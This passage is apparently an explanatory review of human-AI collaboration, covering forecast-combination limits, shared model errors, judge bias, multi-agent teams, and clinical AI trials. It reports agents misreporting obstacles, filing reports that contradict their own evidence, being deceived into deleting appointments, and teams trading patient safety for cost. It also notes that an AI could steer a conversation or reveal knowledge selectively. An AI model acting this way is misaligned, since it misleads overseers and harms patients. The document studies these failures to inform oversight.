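| Learning to defer | Needed, from a stable source | What the system can see shows where the doctor is better |
| Fitting a line within groups | Needed, from a stable source | The doctor's forecasts follow the outcome where the models' do not |
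| Agreement with a common prior | Not needed | Both reason perfectly from the same prior |
| Conversation calibration | Needed, from any source | Both are calibrated given the other's last forecast |
| Bringing all the information together | Needed, from any source | Both also make the best use of their own information, and the weak-learning condition holds |

Agreement with a common prior assumes the most about the agents, but it is the only method that works for a single case without a record. The other methods don't help with a decision that a hospital makes only once or whose result it never learns.

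*Collaborative Prediction* assumes that both agents take part honestly, and warns that a capable AI might steer the conversation towards its own goals. Conversation calibration limits this only partly. An AI that knows every diagnosis but repeats a calibrated doctor's forecast is perfectly conversation-calibrated and contributes nothing. It could also reveal what it knows about only some patients. As long as the AI remains conversation-calibrated, its replies can't be less accurate overall than the doctor's last forecasts, but nothing forces it to remain calibrated.

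## Measured errors of people and AI models, and how AI agents check one another

The guarantees in the last two sections depend on conditions that a hospital usually can't observe, such as agents' errors overlapping little or agents making good use of each other's replies. Researchers have measured how closely people and AI models meet some of these conditions by comparing their answers with known outcomes. Experiments with teams of AI agents also show how often agents test what other agents tell them.

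### People and GPT-5 on the same questions

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder proved that an AI's estimate is much easier to use safely when its errors are not positively correlated with the person's. They also measured this correlation on two sets of questions. The first was 181 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, on which people made 7,383 forecasts and OpenAI's GPT-5 made its own. The second covered 43 social-science survey experiments, for which people and the smaller GPT-5-mini predicted the size of each effect.

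The errors were positively correlated in both sets, at 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on the experiments. Byun and Wilder then tried prompts meant to make the models err differently from people, for example by asking for a second line of reasoning unlike the first. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and question set. A prompt to predict and correct the human error raised the correlation on ForecastBench to 0.995.

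| Questions and prompt | Error correlation | Squared error, calibrated people | Squared error, people and model combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, plain | 0.963 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| ForecastBench, contrarian | 0.498 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| Experiments, plain | 0.216 | 0.00524 | 0.00510 |
| Experiments, contrarian | −0.338 | 0.00524 | 0.00490 |

The largest gain was about 6%, in the one case with a negative correlation. On ForecastBench there was almost none.

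The correlation of 0.963 between GPT-5's errors and people's is weak evidence that they reason almost identically. The error here is the gap between a forecast and the outcome, so it includes whatever nobody could have predicted. Suppose every question is a coin toss, and a person and an AI each forecast 40% or 60% at random, independently of each other. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.96, because both forecasts are too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't. The proofs concern the correlation among questions with the same outcome, which is zero in this example.

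The human forecasts on ForecastBench also look odd. Their squared error before calibration was 0.514, and GPT-5's was 0.451, both worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The contrarian prompt, which told GPT-5 to give an "unreasonable" forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, cut its squared error to 0.216. A mismatch in the data, such as yes and no being swapped for many questions, could explain these results. It would also inflate the correlation, since two good forecasters would appear to make the same large mistakes on those questions.

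Byun and Wilder compare the combination with a baseline of human forecasts that they had already corrected using known outcomes. The correction lowered the squared error on ForecastBench from 0.514 to 0.154, leaving little for the AI to add. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5 would help people who have no record of outcomes to correct their forecasts with.

The results for the experiments are easier to interpret, because an effect size is a quantity and the human forecasts were fairly accurate. However, patterns of shared error found on some topics may not apply to others. Byun and Wilder fitted a weighted sum of the human and AI forecasts on all topics but one, then tested it on the remaining topic. Its squared error for experiments on immigration attitudes was about six times that of a sum fitted on the same topic (0.0029 against 0.0005), though for experiments on framing the two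 errors were nearly the same.

### Mistakes that language models share

Multiple-choice tests give a clearer view of shared mistakes, because they have fixed answers and several ways to be wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards to examine how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. (Two of the paper's authors, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, also wrote the theorem on collaboration strategies.)

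| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. Accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Agents can give the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met might choose the same one. Whatever the cause, these shared errors are a problem for anyone who relies on a vote.

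Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure of similarity allows for the fact that accurate models agree often just by being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest case, with yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they agree on 91% instead, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both test sets.

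This could happen if accurate models only miss hard questions, and hard questions produce similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues checked this and found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Errors in the answer key are another possible cause. If the key is wrong on 2% of questions, two models that answer those questions correctly will both be marked wrong for the same answer. Such cases would be a small share of the errors of models that miss 40% of the test, but could be a large share for models that miss 5%. The two studies overlap, since both use the Hugging Face leaderboard.

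A model marks similar models too leniently because it shares some of their mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right on a multiple-choice version of the test and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy.

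The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, but shared errors persist. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The theorem of Peng and colleagues describes a different failure, in which the combination does worse than the *least* accurate agent. A vote can also fall short of the best model because it includes weaker ones.

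The same paper concludes that the models collectively know nearly everything, because at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. But if each question has four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

### Choosing a different model as the checker

One way to check a model's answers is to have a model from another company review them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this using 15 open-weight models from five families. It measured how often two models both accept the same false claim, an error that looking for disagreements would miss.

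If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, then

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activity, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9% versus 9.8%). When they read the judgments a second way, the correlation was also lower for pairs from different families (0.35 versus 0.42), but the share was slightly higher (8.9% versus 8.4%).

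The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose two models from the same family each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26 and the joint figure to 8.2%. But if the new model accepts 25% of false claims, the joint figure is 9.5%, and most of the benefit is lost. A checker's own accuracy can therefore matter as much as its difference from the model it checks.

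The formula also shows that shared errors can become rarer as models improve, even if their errors become more correlated. Two models that each accept 40% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.2, both accept about 21% of them. Two better models that each accept 10%, with a correlation of 0.5, both accept only 5.5%. But in each pair, the second model misses just over half of the first one's errors, so the better pair is no better at catching the errors that remain.

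Adding checkers may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

Someone without an answer key can still find some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. When the models answered in text, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false, and this method could certify at least 11% as false. It can't detect a shared error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

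### Agents that could not check

Agents in a team can look things up, run code and question each other, which might expose errors that a vote would miss. In practice, some agents have no way to check what the others tell them, and some could check but don't.

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had files and tools that the others could not see. The agents ran on recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The researchers found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source, although agents sometimes redid calculations. They relied partly on automated tagging, which may have missed some cases, and they describe which failures occur rather than how often.

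One task was to say who had won the 2026 World Cup, which took place after the models' training data ended. In one run, the experimenters gave none of the agents web access. Two agents tried to look up the result and failed, and one of them concluded that "two independent agents, two independent checks" had shown that nobody could find the answer. The conclusion was true, but the checks were not independent, because both failed for lack of web access.

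The same reasoning can lead a team to give up when one of its members could have found the answer. In another run, one agent did have web access, but its browsing tool rejected two requests, and the agent told the partner waiting for the result that it couldn't look anything up. It never tried a shell command, though another agent in the same position used one to find that Spain had won. The waiting agent had no web access and couldn't see which tools its partner had tried, so it couldn't check the claim.

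Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that the standard protocols agents use to find each other and advertise their skills have no field for how often an agent gets a task right. A reliable agent and an overconfident one can therefore publish the same description. Mittal suggests first testing an agent on a task whose answer is already known.

Sometimes an agent has the information it needs in one conversation but can't use it in another. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a professor's agent try to arrange a meeting with the agents of up to seven teaching assistants, with ten runs of each setting. In one version, the professor's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the others on GPT-5.4. The professor's agent handled each conversation separately, so it couldn't use what one assistant's agent had said when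 replying to another. With seven assistants, it failed in all ten runs. When it could see all the conversations together, it succeeded in nine of ten.

An agent that can't check a claim can still decline to act on it. In another experiment, Chugh and colleagues had one agent falsely tell another that an appointment in its calendar had been cancelled, to free the slot for a new meeting. The deception worked every time when both agents ran on GPT-5.4, and in 20% to 30% of runs when one of them ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The difference may be partly due to the experimenters having refined their deceptive prompts on GPT-5.4. In one failed attempt, the targeted agent asked for verification and offered another time. In some successful attempts, it noted that nobody had confirmed the cancellation but deleted the appointment anyway.

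### Agents that could check and did not

Some agents in the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues already had the evidence they needed. In a simulated security incident, an analyst agent's own records showed that an attacker had compromised the machine vpn-gw-2. The lead agent had isolated vpn-gw-1 instead. The analyst pointed out the mistake, but the lead refused to change its decision. In its final report, the analyst described the evidence for vpn-gw-2 but still entered vpn-gw-1 as the isolated machine.

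Other cases are harder to classify. In another World Cup run, a coordinator received quotations from news sites and, without opening any of the sites, filed a correct answer with the comment "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions". The paper doesn't make clear whether the coordinator could have opened the sites itself.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of agents failing to use a check they had. It compares a single AI agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and team design.

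In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records, and the experimenters tested the program on 100 others, 28 of whom had sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less, but it couldn't do both. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and sending one home costs $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient, even with no false alarms.

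The agents therefore had to choose between catching cases and saving money, and teams gave up more safety than single agents did. For Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with the team's program than with the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less for the other two models. These figures measure missed cases, not accuracy, because a program that treats fewer people also has fewer false alarms.

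Every agent in the team could run commands in the shared folder, so any of them could have tried the finished program on real patient records. With Mythos Preview, teams did this less often than single agents, found harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. Each programmer had one part of the program to write, and many treated problems elsewhere as somebody else's job.

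Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. The table shows how much each one increased the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points, compared with the ordinary team and averaged over the models. The next column shows the gain that remains after adjusting for whether any agent tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain left after allowing for checks and fixes |
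|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Most of the gain from having a lead disappears after controlling for checks and fixes, which suggests that the lead helped by making sure they happened. The safety document, which the manager wrote at the start, seems instead to have made the programmers more cautious in their own parts. Teams reliably returned to the level of a single agent only when they had both a lead and a document.

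Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety didn't reliably help either. In both cases, agents were asked to do more checking, but no single agent was responsible for making sure the finished program was safe.

The evidence for why the lead helped is weaker than the evidence that it helped. Srinivasan and colleagues used another Claude model to identify checks and fixes in the transcripts, and gave it each program's results. It had to support its labels with quotations, but the results could still have influenced which checks and fixes it identified. Runs in which an agent tested the program may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

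The results were less consistent on a second task, in which agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. The gap between teams and single agents was three points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other models. A lead and a document together closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.7 was the only model for which checks and fixes consistently explained part of the gap.

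A safety lead in a team of agents could run a test that nobody else had run, but because all the agents ran on the same model, it might well misread the result in the same way as the others.

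## Experiments in which people decide with AI advice

A person who gets advice from an AI can follow it in some cases and reject it in others, using knowledge that no formula includes. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to find out how well this works. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI.

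On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' g, which divides the difference in average performance by the standard deviation so that experiments that score performance differently can be compared.

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
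| All | People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Choosing between fixed options | The better of the two alone | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | The better of the two alone | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than the AI | The better of the two alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | The better of the two alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| AI better than people | People alone | 0.74 | 0.63 to 0.85 |

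The losses came from tasks where people chose between fixed options, like the yes-or-no decisions in Peng and colleagues' theorem. The gain on tasks where people created content, such as text or images, could be due to chance, because only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks.

These comparisons mostly use the standard of complementarity. The averages look much better by the standard of reliability, which requires only that the combination do no worse than its weaker member. When the AI was better than people, its advice raised their performance by 0.74 on average. When people were better, they improved further with advice, so the combination also beat the AI. However, results varied widely between experiments, and the combination could still have done worse than both members in individual cases.

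In one set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which the meta-analysis includes, the result of combining people with an AI depended on which was more accurate alone. The AI was right 73% of the time on each task. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

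Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the pattern has a simpler cause, which is that people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Even if they had ignored the AI completely, they would have matched the better of the two when they outperformed the AI, and fallen short of it when the AI outperformed them.

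### Whether people could learn when to trust the AI

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Even with feedback, a person who saw 30 cases could estimate the accuracy of an AI that is right 80% of the time only to within about 14 percentage points.

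In the ten papers that included feedback, people with AI did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), while in the others they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them is weak.

The evidence is stronger for experiments where the AI explained its advice. With explanations but no feedback, g was −0.31. With explanations and feedback, it was 0.30, although the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. People may need to see outcomes before they can tell a good explanation from a bad one, which could explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall benefit from explanations. But only 24 results combined feedback with explanations, and no experiment compared people with and without feedback on the same task, so the difference could come from something else about those experiments.

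### Choosing between a person's answer and an AI's

Another approach is to collect the human and AI answers separately and then pick one. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this on 1,886 questions from nine existing tests. The questions resemble tasks involved in overseeing AI, such as checking facts, reading long documents and spotting deception. More than 420 people took part, with at least three answering each question. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times. The researchers used the most common human answer and the most common AI answer to each question.

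Xu and colleagues dropped one test from this comparison because the AI got almost everything right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate the AI's and people's confidence and to fit rules for choosing between their answers. On the other 952 questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%. The best rule was right 69.3% of the time, about four questions more than the AI alone. They estimate that a study of this size would detect such a small gain only 5.4% of the time, so the true gain may well be zero.

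People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so always choosing the better of the two answers would have improved accuracy over the AI alone by at most about nine percentage points. Rules that chose by confidence gained 0.4 points. For example, one rule used the AI's answer unless its confidence was below a threshold, and another followed whichever side was more confident.

This failed partly because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Calibrating the confidence doesn't fix this, because a forecast can be calibrated even if it gives every answer the same confidence.

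Questions on which the AI had low confidence also tended to be hard for people. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, while people were right 28.4% of the time. Handing these questions to people would usually have lowered accuracy, so the rules kept the AI's answer for roughly 93% to 99% of all questions.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, 2026) repeated the exercise under conditions better suited to collaboration. They used Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, and chose 3,957 questions from tests on which both people and AI make many mistakes. A vote of three people was right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so always picking the better of the two answers would have given 78.0% accuracy.

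Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. For each combination, they reported the result of whichever rule did best on the test questions, which favours the rules. The average result was still 0.3 points below that of people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

They also had a language model choose based on what each question was about. This method found more of the cases where people were right and the AI was wrong than one of the confidence measures did, but it also overruled more of the AI's correct answers.

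### Showing people the AI's answers

On the questions where the AI was least confident, Xu and colleagues also showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, which exceeded the AI's 37.7% by less than one question in 122.

Most of the improvement came from people adopting the AI's correct answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. Weighted by the number of questions of each kind, these gains account for 6.6 and 3.3 points of the total gain of 9.9. People tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

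In a second kind of help, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered most of them, and gave people the ones it was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 10 to 25 points on three of the tests but fell by 42 points on a test of graduate-level science. Each figure is based on at most about 30 questions.

Splitting up the questions didn't help people detect deception at all. If a suspicious conversation was about gardening, for example, the AI produced smaller questions about gardening, so people were never asked to judge whether the speaker was being deceptive.

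Shi and colleagues tested similar kinds of help. The table shows how people's accuracy differed from that of people without help, in percentage points.

| Help | All questions | Questions the AI got right | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three possible answers, from Sonnet | −0.8 | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Smaller questions, mostly answered in advance, from Gemini | +2.0 | +11.5 | −14.4 |

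Without help, people were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, but with Sonnet's suggestions they were right on only 20.6%. Gemini's help made people more accurate overall, but they corrected fewer of its mistakes. This matters if people are there to catch what the AI misses. For example, people without help recognised 89.7% of unsafe plans by AI agents, compared with 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's help.

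These differences may not be due to the help alone, because the paper does not present its comparison as a controlled experiment. On two of the eight tests, which together supplied almost 40% of the questions, the AI that helped people had no web search, while the AI whose answers set the benchmark had it. This could be why accuracy on one of these two tests fell by 26 points with Sonnet's suggestions.

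### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight and ignored overlap

Unlike the participants in these two studies, who were not experts, all 227 participants in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues were professional radiologists. They sometimes had the patient's history, which the AI was never given, but the AI's predictions were still more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. The experiment measured accuracy by agreement with the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

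Seeing the AI's prediction reduced the average gap between the radiologists' forecasts and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not make the radiologists' forecasts more accurate on average. Their forecasts improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when the AI was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of information. In the model that fits best,

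log-odds of the final forecast = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × log-odds of the radiologist's own forecast

In the opening pneumonia case, a doctor who used these weights would raise their estimate from 30% to only about 40%, compared with 63% when both forecasts get full weight.

Giving the AI's advice too little weight can't explain why it did harm, because a small adjustment in the right direction is still an improvement. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and one's own can explain the harm, because it may lead people to adjust in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 20% of patients, and from the same X-ray a radiologist estimates a 60% chance of the condition and the AI estimates 40%. The AI's estimate is above 20%, so on its own it seems to be evidence for the condition. But if the AI usually estimates 55% when a radiologist estimates 60%, then 40% is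 evidence against it. A radiologist who overlooks this will raise their estimate when they should lower it.

The table shows how far AI advice moved the radiologists' forecasts towards or away from the experts' verdict, which is coded as 0 or 1. Negative numbers are improvements. The last two columns give the fitted models' predictions for someone who uses the advice perfectly and for someone whose only mistake is to give it too little weight. The bottom row is the average of the other rows, weighted by their shares.

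| What ignoring overlap does to the evidence | Share of forecasts | Measured change | Perfect use | Too little weight only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses its direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 | −0.060 |
| Makes it look too strong | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 | −0.008 |
| Doesn't exaggerate it | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.143 |
| All | 100% | +0.002 | −0.077 | −0.054 |

The average distance from the experts' verdict was 0.22, so perfect use of the AI would have removed about a third of it. Someone whose only error was giving the AI too little weight would have kept about 70% of that improvement. Ignoring overlap therefore seems to have caused most of the loss. This split is rough, since the model without overlap errors also assumes radiologists gave the AI about twice as much weight.

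Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually assign each case to either the AI or a radiologist. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than radiologists who could see its prediction. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. Showing them the prediction also didn't save time.

The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of missing an illness. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray alone, this division lowers the cost of wrong decisions and saves $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time. If radiologists used the AI's predictions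 perfectly, the best division would have them work with the AI far more often.

The AI's confidence was useful for assigning cases here because the radiologists were better than the AI on cases where its confidence was low. It was almost useless in the study by Xu and colleagues, where the participants were worse than the AI even on those cases.

### A screening trial in which AI support helped

A Swedish breast cancer screening trial used AI mainly to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

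- One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9.
- Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and the second could see the first one's assessment.
- For the 1% with the highest risk, radiologists had instructions to call the woman back for further tests unless the AI had obviously raised a false alarm.

Radiologists saw the score for every mammogram. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images unaided and then looked at the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

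*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. The AI group also needed 44.2% fewer readings, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

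These percentages count a cancer as missed if it was diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. The published rates imply about 82 such cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group. The standard group had only about 11 more missed cancers, so most of the 76 extra cancers that screening found in the AI group had no counterpart in the standard group during follow-up. Many of the extra cancers were invasive, and finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

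The trial shows that AI support improved on standard practice, but it can't show complementarity, because it had no group in which the AI decided alone. Radiologists made every decision in both groups, and the AI never analysed the standard group's mammograms. The trial's results would be the same whether the AI alone, with the same rate of false alarms, would have found 75% of cancers, in which case the radiologists improved on its performance, or 85%, in which case they made it worse.

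The second possibility is realistic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI with human readers on 115,973 past cases. The AI alone found a larger share of cancers than the first reader, the second reader or their joint decision, and was at most slightly worse at clearing healthy women. It would have called back more women than the first reader (6.5% compared with 5.5%), which may partly explain why it found more cancers. In another Swedish study, reported by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, AI alone did about as well as two radiologists.

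The improvement in the Swedish trial would hardly show up in accuracy as the theorem of Peng and colleagues defines it. Fewer than 1% of the women had cancer, so accuracy was about 98% in both groups, and a programme that never called anyone back would have been over 99% accurate.

### Human bias and missing knowledge

These experiments can't confirm or refute the theorem, which is proved for the worst case with fixed rules and calibrated agents. People are often miscalibrated, and they base their decisions on more than two forecasts. Experimenters also pick tasks for their own reasons, so the share of experiments with bad results doesn't show how common bad settings are in practice. When a combination does badly, people may be misusing the advice, or nobody may know when each side is right.

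The rules that chose between separate answers help to tell these causes apart, because they used answers from people who had not seen the AI's advice and so couldn't have misused it. Xu and colleagues fitted these rules to 634 questions with known answers, but the rules still gained almost nothing. Missing knowledge can therefore prevent complementarity even without any bias in how people use advice.

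It is harder to show that people who saw the AI's answers were biased. They corrected fewer of its mistakes, but so would someone who used the advice sensibly. A person who always copied Sonnet would correct none of its mistakes and still be right on 65.3% of questions, compared with 62.5% for people without help.

Even the radiologists' errors may partly reflect missing knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues measured these errors against a forecaster who knows how the AI's predictions and the radiologist's own forecasts relate to the experts' verdict. The radiologists didn't know this. Before they started, they learned only how accurate the AI had been in earlier research and saw 50 X-rays with its predictions. The paper leaves open whether they reasoned badly or had a mistaken picture of the AI and reasoned well from it. Treating the two forecasts as independent is a natural guess for someone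 who doesn't know how they are related.

An experiment could separate the two causes by giving some radiologists a table of how often past patients were ill for each pair of forecasts. If these radiologists did about as well as the best rule based on the table, the main problem for the others would be lack of knowledge. If they did no better than radiologists without the table, the main problem would be how people use advice.

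## What the limits mean for people who oversee AI advisers

A doctor who sees an AI's forecast and makes the final decision is using a collaboration strategy in the sense of Peng and colleagues, as long as the doctor decides only from their own forecast and the AI's, and always treats the same pair of forecasts the same way. Under the theorem Peng and colleagues prove, the doctor's only safe options are to always accept the AI's advice, always ignore it, or follow one of the two forecasts unless the other is certain. Under the third option, a doctor who normally accepts the advice would overrule the AI only when certain that it is wrong.

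Real overseers overrule an AI when they are fairly sure, and they often know things that neither forecast reflects, such as a symptom the patient mentioned on the way out. The theorem doesn't show that overruling the AI is a mistake, but it does mean that the hospital can't tell from the forecasts alone whether the doctor's interventions help.

### What overruling is worth

Suppose the overseer of a yes-or-no decision overrules the AI in a share s of all cases, and the AI was wrong in a share q of those. Overruling corrects a mistake whenever the AI was wrong and creates one whenever it was right. Compared with always accepting the AI's advice,

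change in accuracy = s × q − s × (1 − q) = s × (2q − 1)

For example, a doctor overrules the AI for 5% of 1,000 patients, and the AI was wrong about 40% of those. The doctor corrects 20 mistakes and makes 30 new ones, so accuracy falls by one percentage point:

0.05 × (2 × 0.4 − 1) = −0.01

Overruling raises accuracy only if q is above 50%. In the two wards with 76 patients, q is 30% for a doctor who overrules the AI whenever the doctor is more confident. If a doctor overrules the AI about the two disputed patients in hospitals A and B, q is 0% in hospital A and 100% in hospital B.

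The better the AI is, the harder it is for the doctor to pick out cases where it is wrong at least half the time. If the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, the doctor must find cases where it is wrong at least 2.5 times as often as usual. If it is wrong in 1%, the doctor must find cases where it is wrong at least 50 times as often. So when the hospital installs a better AI, a doctor whose skill stays the same can go from improving decisions to making them worse.

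### When one mistake is worse than the other

Let m be the cost of missing an illness and f the cost of treating a healthy patient. The average value of overruling the AI once is then

changing "no" to "yes": q × m − (1 − q) × f

changing "yes" to "no": q × f − (1 − q) × m

If missing an illness is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, changing a "no" to a "yes" is worthwhile when q is above 10%, but changing a "yes" to a "no" is worthwhile only when q is above 90%. In the example where q is 40%, the 50 interventions lower accuracy by one percentage point whichever way they change the answers. But if all 50 changed "no" to "yes", they would do as much good as avoiding 150 unnecessary treatments, while if all 50 changed "yes" to "no", they would do as much harm as 250 unnecessary treatments.

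The AI may already account for the harms of missed illness and unnecessary treatment by recommending treatment for anyone with more than a 10% chance of being ill. If it is calibrated, at most 10% of the patients it would leave untreated are ill, so the doctor again has to find cases where it is wrong more often than usual.

### Auditing the overruled cases

A hospital can estimate q by finding out the true diagnosis of each patient for whom the doctor overruled the AI. It can leave out the other patients, because the AI's decision stood for them. It doesn't need to know how accurate the doctor or the AI is overall, or how often patients are ill for each pair of forecasts.

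If q is 40%, Hoeffding's inequality implies that 150 overruled cases are enough to show with 95% confidence that q is below one half. A doctor who sees ten patients a day and overrules the AI on 5% of them would take 300 days to collect that many cases. If q is 20%, 17 cases are enough, which takes about five weeks. An audit can therefore detect a very harmful overseer quickly, provided the doctor, the AI and the mix of patients stay the same.

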